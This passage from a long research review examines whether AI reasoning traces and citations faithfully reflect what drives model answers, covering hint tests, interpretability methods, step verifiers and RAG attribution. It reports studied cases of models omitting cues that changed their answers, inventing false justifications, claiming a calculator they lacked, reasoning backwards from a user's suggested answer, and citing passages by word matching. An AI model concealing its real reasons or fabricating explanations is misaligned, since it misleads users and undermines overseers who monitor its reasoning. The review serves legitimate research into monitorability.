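Many users see only the final answer, which mentions the cue far less often than the trace does. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are short and leave out most of the trace, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models were hiding the cue in particular, though Young describes it as suppression.

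### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

A hint test only works on models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test becomes less informative as models improve and stop following them. This had not yet happened with the open models and blunt cues in Young's study, where the cues still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues propose a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

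They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of, for example, a patient who may have heart disease. Each model answered yes or no and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer for a patient who differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

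gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictor models predicted wrongly after reading them.

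Some of the gain could come from any sensible explanation of the same answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack, but around nine tenths of the gain remained without that information.

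These results are compatible with the omissions in hint tests. An explanation can correctly report that age and chest pain mattered, and so help with the next patient, but omit a doctor's remark that changed this answer. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) therefore want developers to publish results from several types of test, and cite the evaluation by Mayne and colleagues as one way to compare models from different companies. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. The published results are mixed. Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning are improving in its more powerful models, whereas OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that its traces are less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model.

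### Opposite questions, same answer

Models might omit influences only when researchers create those influences artificially, by planting cues. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting any. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions comparing places, films, books and people. In each pair, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered each question ten times.

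Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse question, it wrote that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in a meaningful sense, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

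Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across all questions of the same type, the model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. The rates for ten of the models were:

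| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (without instruction training) | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04 |

These rates are not comparable to the much higher omission rates in hint tests, because a hint test counts only the cases where a cue changed the answer, while this table counts every pair.

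Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with up to 64,000 reasoning tokens than with 1,024. In its longer reasoning, it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information when it reasoned for less time.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and each trace might accurately reflect that recall. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs differed in their facts but not their argument, for example by giving two release dates for the same film. In a median of 18%, only the argument changed, as with the salt flat, and recall cannot explain those pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues think many of the changed facts are rationalisations too, since the model gets the fact right for one question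 and wrong for its reverse, but the evidence for this is weaker.

They also estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous after filtering. Ambiguous questions can't account for GPT-4o mini's 13.49%, but they could explain most of a rate as low as DeepSeek-R1's 0.37%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava accept that traces leave out cues. When they ran the hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the kept traces failed for each dataset and cue. But they object to calling those traces unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components that work at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to be selective. A trace that omits the cue may therefore be incomplete without misdescribing the reasoning it reports. The hint test can't distinguish an incomplete trace from one that misdescribes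 the reasoning, and it can also pass a trace that names a cue which played no part in the decision.

Part of their evidence is that replacing the trace with dots, or unlearning its steps, often changes the answer even when the trace fails the hint test. They also measured how much of a cue's influence passes through the written steps. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace that the model writes for it. Let *x*′ be the question with the cue and *c*′ the trace that the model writes for that version, and let *p* be the probability of the answer that the cue points to. Then

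direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

For the indirect effect, the model gets the original question, without the cue, together with the trace it wrote when the cue was present. Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 0.05 with the original question and its own trace. If swapping in the trace written with the cue raises the probability to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.40. That much of the cue's influence comes through the written steps, even if they never mention the professor.

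With the professor cue, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. For Llama-3-8B on two of the datasets, more of the cue's influence passed through the trace than through the direct route. The results varied by model and cue. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, traces written under the metadata cue made the cued answer less likely.

This is good evidence that such traces affect the model's decision. But a trace can pass on an influence without revealing it to a reader. For example, if the claim that "outside the eighteen" is not a soccer phrase appeared before the original question, it might well push a model towards "implausible" and so produce a large indirect effect. A reader would still not learn that the worked examples had led the model to make that claim.

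Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would name the cue if it had more chances. They sampled 128 traces per question and kept the *n* traces that led to the cued answer. If *m* of these name the cue, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces names it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 20 traces, two of which name the cue, the score is 0.10 for one trace and 0.45 for five. For the professor cue, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at 16 traces, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For cues hidden in metadata or in black squares that marked an answer, more traces hardly helped.

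They take the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the score rises with *k* whenever any trace names the cue. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of doing so, 16 traces would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, though people normally read only one trace. Flat curves would appear whenever that chance is close to zero, so they need no special explanation either.

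The model that judged these traces was also unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked as naming the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that named it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on traces that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held. The score for repeated attempts relies on the same judge, so it is less trustworthy.

Their reply doesn't refute the finding that traces omit cues. In each case kept for analysis, the answer changed when the cue appeared, so apart from random variation, a trace that doesn't mention the cue has left out something that changed the answer. This doesn't show that the steps in the trace played no part, or that the model made them up to hide the cue's influence.

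### Showing that a reason is false

Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, draws the same distinction between omitting a cue and inventing a justification. It reports that Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues, and that the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. According to Young, when such training made models use a cue more, their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

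A model may have relied on the reason it gave even if that reason is false, as Claude 1.0 may have done with its mistaken claim about soccer. To show that a stated reason did not decide the answer, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the answer changes too.

Turpin and colleagues tested models with short passages about people from different social groups. In one, a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. One of them asks about prices while the other fidgets with their pockets, and a second version swaps these details. GPT-3.5 chose the Black man both times. When he asked about prices, it wrote that this suggested he wanted to buy something, and when he fidgeted, it wrote that he could be looking for money or drugs. Swapping the details didn't change the answer, so neither detail can have decided it, and neither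 trace mentioned a stereotype.

Mayne and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-5.2. In a dilemma about a car, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to stay on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the principle could not have been the whole reason for its first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes it less likely that the reversal was random.

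### With the passage in view

Most hint tests use exam questions that a model answers from memory. In reading comprehension, the text often settles the answer. If a user added to the Watts question that a professor believes the father was born on 19 December 1967, a capable model that could see both sentences would probably still answer 5 May 1939, and the case would drop out of the test. A rate of 25% or 75% on exam questions therefore doesn't show how often a cue would go unmentioned in reading comprehension, where it would rarely change the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful traces more often on questions where the model's initial belief was weak. This finding fits that expectation, but only indirectly.

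The models' explanations could mislead even when the evidence was in the prompt, as it was with the passages about drug buyers and the patient descriptions, because that evidence left the answer open. The results from hint tests probably apply best to questions like these, where a reader has to weigh incomplete evidence, and least to questions with one clearly stated answer.

The hint test can miss a model's reliance on a cue that points to the *right* answer. If the professor had said 5 May 1939, a model could have taken the date from the remark and then cited the two sentences about the Watts family. The test would discard this case because the model's answer would be the same with and without the cue. To detect the reliance, researchers would have to change the date in the passage and see whether the answer matches the new date or the professor's.

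A trace can also omit the birth-date shortcut. This influence comes from the passage itself, so researchers have no remark to remove to test for it. They could instead add another person's birth date, much as Jiang and Bansal added fake documents. If the answer switched to the new date, they could check whether the trace mentioned picking a date without first working out whose it was, and count how many did.

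## Do the model's internal computations follow the written steps?

Two models could write identical traces even if one works out who Erik Watts's father is before giving a birth date and the other takes the only birth date in the passage. Their activations should still differ, because only the model that identifies the father needs that information to reach the date. But activations are unlabelled numbers, so it is hard to find out what they represent and whether the model uses that information.

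### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer updates this list using the hidden states of that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next.

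Probing means reading information from hidden states before the last layer. One common method, the logit lens, applies the model's final calculation early, say after layer 20 of 32, to see which words the model favours at that stage. Another, Patchscopes, copies a hidden state into a different prompt that gets the model to describe what the state represents. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise one kind of information.

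Probing can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. A researcher could probably read "Bill Watts" from the hidden states of a model that takes the only date in the passage, simply because the name is in the text. To find out whether the name matters, the researcher has to change it and watch the answer. In patching, they replace a hidden state, or part of one, with a state recorded from another run. If they put another wrestler in the place of Bill Watts and the answer changed to that man's birth date, the answer must have depended on who the father was. In ablation, they remove information instead. If *d* is the direction (a list of numbers scaled to length 1) that represents the information, then removing it from a hidden state *h* gives

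h′ = h − (h · d) d

This is causal evidence because everything else in the run stays the same. It can still mislead, as cutting sentences from a text can. The altered state may be unlike anything the network normally produces, or the model may have another way to reach the answer.

### Two hops without writing anything down

Two-hop questions suit these methods because researchers know which middle step to look for. In the studies below, the model has to recall the facts from memory, so the prompt doesn't name the bridge entity. The model also has to answer immediately, without writing a trace.

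In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase about the singer to measure how strongly the model favoured Wonder's name. They then repeated the measurement with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the original song gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance is 50%. For the second hop, they shifted the hidden state in the direction that makes Wonder's name more likely and checked whether the output moved closer to the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 61% to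 65% of cases, and larger models did no better.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of the prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But we would expect about 45% (0.71 × 0.64) if success on one test were unrelated to success on the other. So there is little sign that, on average, a model uses Wonder more readily on the prompts where it recalls him. The second test also measures only the direction of a tiny change, not whether the change would be large enough to alter the answer.

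Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of question. In the largest model, both tests succeeded on more than 64% of the prompts for 12 of the 52 types. Success rates were high in all three model sizes for questions about the national anthem of a country led by a named president. Yang and colleagues looked at only one layer at a time. They expect the real pathway to be spread over several layers and tokens, which would mean their figures are too low.

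### When the first hop comes too late

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity, which links the two facts, is John Lennon. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped prompts that a model still answered correctly when the song or the word "performer" was removed. They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity in the model's internal representations at the end of the song's title. The table compares prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

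| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity found, right / wrong answers (%) | Average layer where it first appeared, right / wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56 / 41 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49 / 48 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46 / 46 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63 / 57 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75 / 78 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66 |
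| Pythia 12B (36) | 73 / 61 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63 |

The final answer appeared later than the bridge entity, at the end of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, for instance, the bridge entity appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17. To see whether information passed from one place to the other, Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from reading the hidden states at the end of the title, seven layers at a time. With this test and two kinds of probing, they detected the transfer in 71% to 97% of cases. (A case counted if any of the three methods found it, so not all of this evidence is causal.)

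They attribute the failures to the model passing through its layers only once. If it identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer of a fresh run, which sent it through the middle layers again. Patches made at the end of the title corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers (last column).

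These percentages are probably upper limits. A repair counted if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some repairs may have happened by chance. The average layer at which the bridge entity appeared gives only mixed support, because it was later for wrong answers in four of the models but slightly earlier in the other two.

If the explanation is right, it also suggests why a reasoning trace helps. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next computation at the first layer, so every layer can process it. If the model can't answer a question without writing out the steps, its answer would depend on the written step.

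How often models succeed without writing out the steps depends heavily on the type of bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports overall success rates of 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. When the bridge entity was a country, the rates were 82.6% for Claude and 84.5% for GPT-4o, compared with 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

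### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a two-hop answer in much more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic ran the study on its own small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin".

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the network using 30 million "features". Many of these correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to others and to the answer. After they pruned the graph and grouped similar features by hand, it contained a path in which Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital"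 together led to Austin. They also found a shortcut alongside these two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the answer depended on an internal step that represents the state.

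A written trace saying that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas would therefore match part of this computation but leave out the shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only the successes. Even in those cases, they estimate they found a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The experiment is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can take both steps internally, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

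### Three traces compared with the computation

The same study compares three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's traces with their attribution graphs. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, it did so by computing the square root of 64, which matches its trace.

In the other two traces, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, but an incomplete graph could have missed the calculation.

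In the third case, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Solving it required multiplying the cosine by 5. The graph indicates that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the cosine. A reader who checked this with a calculator might not object, since the true value (in radians) is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The trace was still misleading, because it presented the final answer as following from a cosine that the model had worked out from the user's answer.

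Two further experiments support this account. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, the cosine trace ended at whatever number the user suggested, but the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8.

Varying the suggestion requires no access to the network, and a hint test would also have caught this case. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the argument. It doesn't explain why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method takes as given which tokens the model attends to. The researchers also already had a clear idea of what they would find, and checking an unfamiliar trace would be harder.

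### When the answer is settled

Attribution graphs cover a few tokens at a time, but a current reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Researchers have therefore asked the simpler question of when the answer stops changing in a long trace.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces short after every sentence, as Lanham and colleagues had done with much shorter ones. After each cut, they forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence, *p*. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises the confidence most:

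i* = the sentence i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 with no trace and 0.15, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first three sentences. The largest rise, 0.75, comes with the second sentence, so that sentence is the boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle abruptly.

The traces came from three open-weight models working on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Google's gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after only 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude questions a model could answer without a trace. On those questions, even more of the text would come after the answer was settled.

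Next, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics problems, moving each up or down by at most 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% for changes before it. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

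This comparison may understate the importance of the later text. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later text, the model still had the intact earlier part to work from. When they altered the earlier part, they removed everything after it, so nothing that followed could offset the change. Altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text did have some effect.

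Much of the text after the boundary consists of doubts and rechecking. Rechecking can be useful even when the answer stays the same, since a person who checks a sum and finds it correct doesn't change their answer either. To test whether the rechecking catches errors, one would have to insert an error before the boundary and let the model continue. Scalena and colleagues caution against treating the later text as useless, and they note that forcing an answer may make a model commit to one when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

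Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each step of a trace, they used the logit lens to check whether the probability of the correct answer inside the network had passed 0.3, and whether the trace had already stated that answer. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task.

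A mismatch can be harmless, because someone who has already solved a problem may still write out the steps before giving the answer. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model continued to write. They call these "confabulated steps", but they mean the label to describe only the timing. The 58.0% is a share of the mismatches, so it doesn't mean that more than half of all steps are empty.

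They also tested the effects of the steps and the signal. Replacing the text of steps that were purely of this type had almost no effect on accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In another experiment, removing the direction for the answer from one 32-billion-parameter model's hidden states changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases. This is good evidence that the signal can affect the answer, but it comes from 20 questions and the most effective of several settings.

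The models tended to gain more accuracy from writing a trace on tasks where the timing matched worse (a correlation of −0.42). This relationship depends largely on one planning benchmark, so it may not be general. Still, it shows that a trace can help a model reach an answer without reliably indicating when the model reached it.

Other evidence suggests that models use more of the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models increasing portions of their own traces and measured the probability of the final answer. For nearly all of the models, the average probability kept rising towards the end of the trace. This mainly counts against the idea that these models fix most of their answers near the start. It is compatible with the earlier results, because an average over many questions would rise gradually even if each answer settled abruptly, at different points in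 the trace.

### What a model could put into words

Even a trace written purely to report the computation could include only what the model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic released in July 2026, investigates which internal content the model can verbalize. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the rest to the brain's control of posture and breathing, which people don't normally notice.

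The paper introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the hidden state would affect what the model writes at that point and later, and they average the results over a thousand prompts. This lets them turn any hidden state into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to write. The averaging is meant to separate what a model could express in general from what it happens to write in one context.

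When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The model was tracking its progress in a form it could have expressed but didn't.

Only a few of these representations are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features lie outside them. With these representations suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for reasoning traces, because the steps readers most want to see seem to be ones a model can put into words. The results also support Zaman and Srivastava's point that any written account has to be selective, because if most of the processing can't be put into words, a trace will omit it however the model was trained.

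In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which rules out "Bill Watts" and most other full names. Its word lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In five of the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity first appeared, on average, in those layers. If Claude works similarly, the lens could miss the moment when Claude identifies Erik Watts's father. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but outsiders can't reproduce the examples from Claude because they don't have its weights.

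## Can a person or a program check the steps?

Someone who wants to know when Erik Watts's father was born can use the path and the text alone to check whether the steps shown establish the date. They can do this no matter who or what wrote the path, and they may not care how the model found the date.

### Three checks on one path

A reader can ask whether the source supports each step that states a fact, whether each conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and whether the steps together suffice for the answer. Take this invented path for the Watts question:

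1. Erik Watts is the son of Bill Watts.
2. Bill Watts wrestled under the name William F. Watts Jr.
3. William F. Watts Jr. was born on 5 May 1939.
4. So Erik Watts's father was born on 5 May 1939.

The answer is correct. The text supports steps 1 and 3, but neither of its two sentences mentions the name Bill Watts used in the ring, so step 2 fails the first check. Step 4 passes the second check because it follows if the first three steps are true. The checker has to assume they are, or one unsupported step would count against the path twice. The path passes the third check because the steps together give the date the question asks for.

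Deleting step 2 leaves only facts that have support, but step 4 no longer follows, because Bill and William could be different men. A better step 2 would give the reasons for treating them as the same man, which are strong but not conclusive.

The third check, whether the path is enough to answer the question, catches a different fault. Suppose the question asks for a date, and a path goes from "Erik is the son of Bill Watts" and "Bill Watts is in the WWE Hall of Fame" to "Erik's father is in the Hall of Fame". The text supports both facts and the conclusion follows, but the path contains no date. Some dataset builders have run this check on gold explanations. R4C asked workers whether a derivation was enough to answer the question, and Cui and colleagues ran the check for ExpMRC.

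Passing all three checks does not establish faithfulness. The model that picks the only birth date and then copies two sentences to print beside it also passes them, if the reader accepts that Bill is William.

### Labelling the steps of real answers

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people check reasoning paths written by three language models. They used these checks to build REVEAL, a dataset for testing verifiers, which are programs that judge whether the steps of a path are right. REVEAL has 704 questions from four datasets, including StrategyQA and MuSiQue, and 1,002 answers with an average of 3.4 steps each.

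Annotators first marked whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. For a fact, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program and decided whether a paragraph fully supported, partly supported or contradicted the step, or did none of these. For an inference, they decided whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps, taking every stated fact as true. In one example path, the stated populations are 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and the conclusion is that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as correct logic. REVEAL has no separate label for sufficiency, but the last step has to state the answer, so judging whether that step follows largely tests sufficiency too.

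Five people labelled each step, after three pilot rounds to choose and train them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was still only 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues made a separate set of the 18% of answers that had at least one step on which no three annotators agreed. Disagreements about support often arose because annotators differed on how much general knowledge to bring in, while those about logic often involved a calculation or a unit. So some steps have no agreed label to test a program against, and the scores below come only from answers where people mostly agreed.

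Annotators found 87.5% of the models' inferences correct, but the retrieved paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps. Just 200 of the 1,002 answers passed on every step.

A step can fail the support check and still be true. Jacovi and colleagues looked at 40 steps for which the search had found no support, and 21 were true. In most of those cases, the paragraph was relevant but the reader needed one more fact, such as which teams play in Spain's top football league. A quarter of REVEAL's questions also ask for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, and Wikipedia is little help with those.

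### How well programs do it

The next table shows how well five verifiers reproduced the human labels. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each label, out of 100. A verifier can't score well by always giving the more common label. About 80% of the inferences are correct, so a program that accepted all of them would have an F1 of 89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", for an average of 44.

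| Verifier | Is the step supported? | Supported, contradicted or neither? | Does the step follow? | Whole path, judged at once | Whole path, judged step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 | – | – |

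The T5 classifier judged support best, although it is much smaller than the others. Its developers had trained it to decide whether one text follows from another, which is nearly the same task. But on chains of inference, it scored about as well as a program that gives every step the same label. The four language models tended to accept both sound and unsound inferences.

The models that wrote the paths had more trouble with facts, and the verifiers had more trouble with logic. This matters for long paths, where readers are most tempted to leave the checking to a program. A verifier can fairly easily catch a false birth date if someone supplies the right paragraph, but it has more trouble noticing that step 4 of the Watts path doesn't follow without step 2.

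The last two columns compare two ways of judging a whole path. About 80% of the paths contain an error, so a program that rejected every path would score 44. Three of the four models scored lower than 44 when they judged a path all at once. All four improved when they judged each step separately and rejected the path if any step failed.

This rule rejects a larger share of sound paths as they get longer. If a verifier wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, and its errors are independent, a path of four sound steps passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and a path of 40 passes only 1.5%.

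Verifiers can be useful even if they are unreliable on single steps. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) sampled 40 paths per question and picked the one its verifiers scored highest. Across nine datasets, that path led to the right answer 12.6 percentage points more often than a random path did. But most of this gain was available without a verifier, because picking the path to which the model assigned the highest probability was only 1.4 points worse on average. It also did better than the verifiers on both symbol-manipulation puzzles. On StrategyQA, the verifiers beat random choice by only 1.2 points. The test also counts any path with a right answer as a success, which would include a path like the one with the invented ring name.

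All of these verifiers are built on models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. Stronger models can still accept a bad argument. For example, the jury that Li, Ma and colleagues described in 2026 approved a false claim about null characters.

Current reasoning traces are also harder to check than those in REVEAL, where each step is a separate sentence that the model does not later retract. Jacovi and colleagues note that other formats would first need a way to extract the claims. A reasoning model may write that Bill Watts was born in 1949, then reread the passage and correct the year. A verifier that rejects a path for any false step would reject this one, even though the final argument is sound. To judge it correctly, the program must first identify the steps that the model withdrew.

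### A citation can be right without having been used

Many systems now search for documents, answer from them and attach a citation to each statement. The reader can then run the first check by opening the cited document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that the document may support the statement without having had any part in producing it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for such systems.)

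Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another that it has the best nightlife. The model may have taken the answer from the first document, or it may have already had the answer from its training and then looked for a document that matched. The reader sees the same citation to the first document in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation, which can also lead a model to cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin".

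The paper defines a citation as faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Unlike the usual meaning of faithfulness, this definition requires the citation to be correct. If a model misread a document about Berlin and cited it for the resulting false statement, the citation would name the document the model used, but it would not be faithful by this definition.

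Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence for the answer, so the model should not cite the altered passage.

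When they added the phrase to a random passage and it came up again in the answer, the model cited that passage for it 12% of the time. The figure was 57% for passages the model had considered relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

This is good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence for the paper's summary claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, because that figure comes from doctored passages. The model might also take a relevant passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" as real support. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that they tested only one model.

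To check that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a reader needs only a trustworthy document that states it. This is true even when a system answers first and searches for documents afterwards, which means its citations can't be faithful.

Wallat and colleagues mention law and medicine as fields where readers can't easily judge the support for a statement, because the documents are complex and a statement can look better supported than it is. Another danger is that a model cites selectively. Suppose a model learned an outdated drug dose in training and cites the one retrieved document out of five that still gives it. A reader who opens that document finds the dose and accepts it, without learning that the other four documents contradict it. A model that had worked from the documents instead of its training would have been more likely to detect the conflict.

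An answer can also include citations but have none for the fact the question asked about. One question in the paper asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but not for "three months". Common scores average only over the citations that are present, so an answer like this can still score well.

### Overlap with gold sentences and users' judgements

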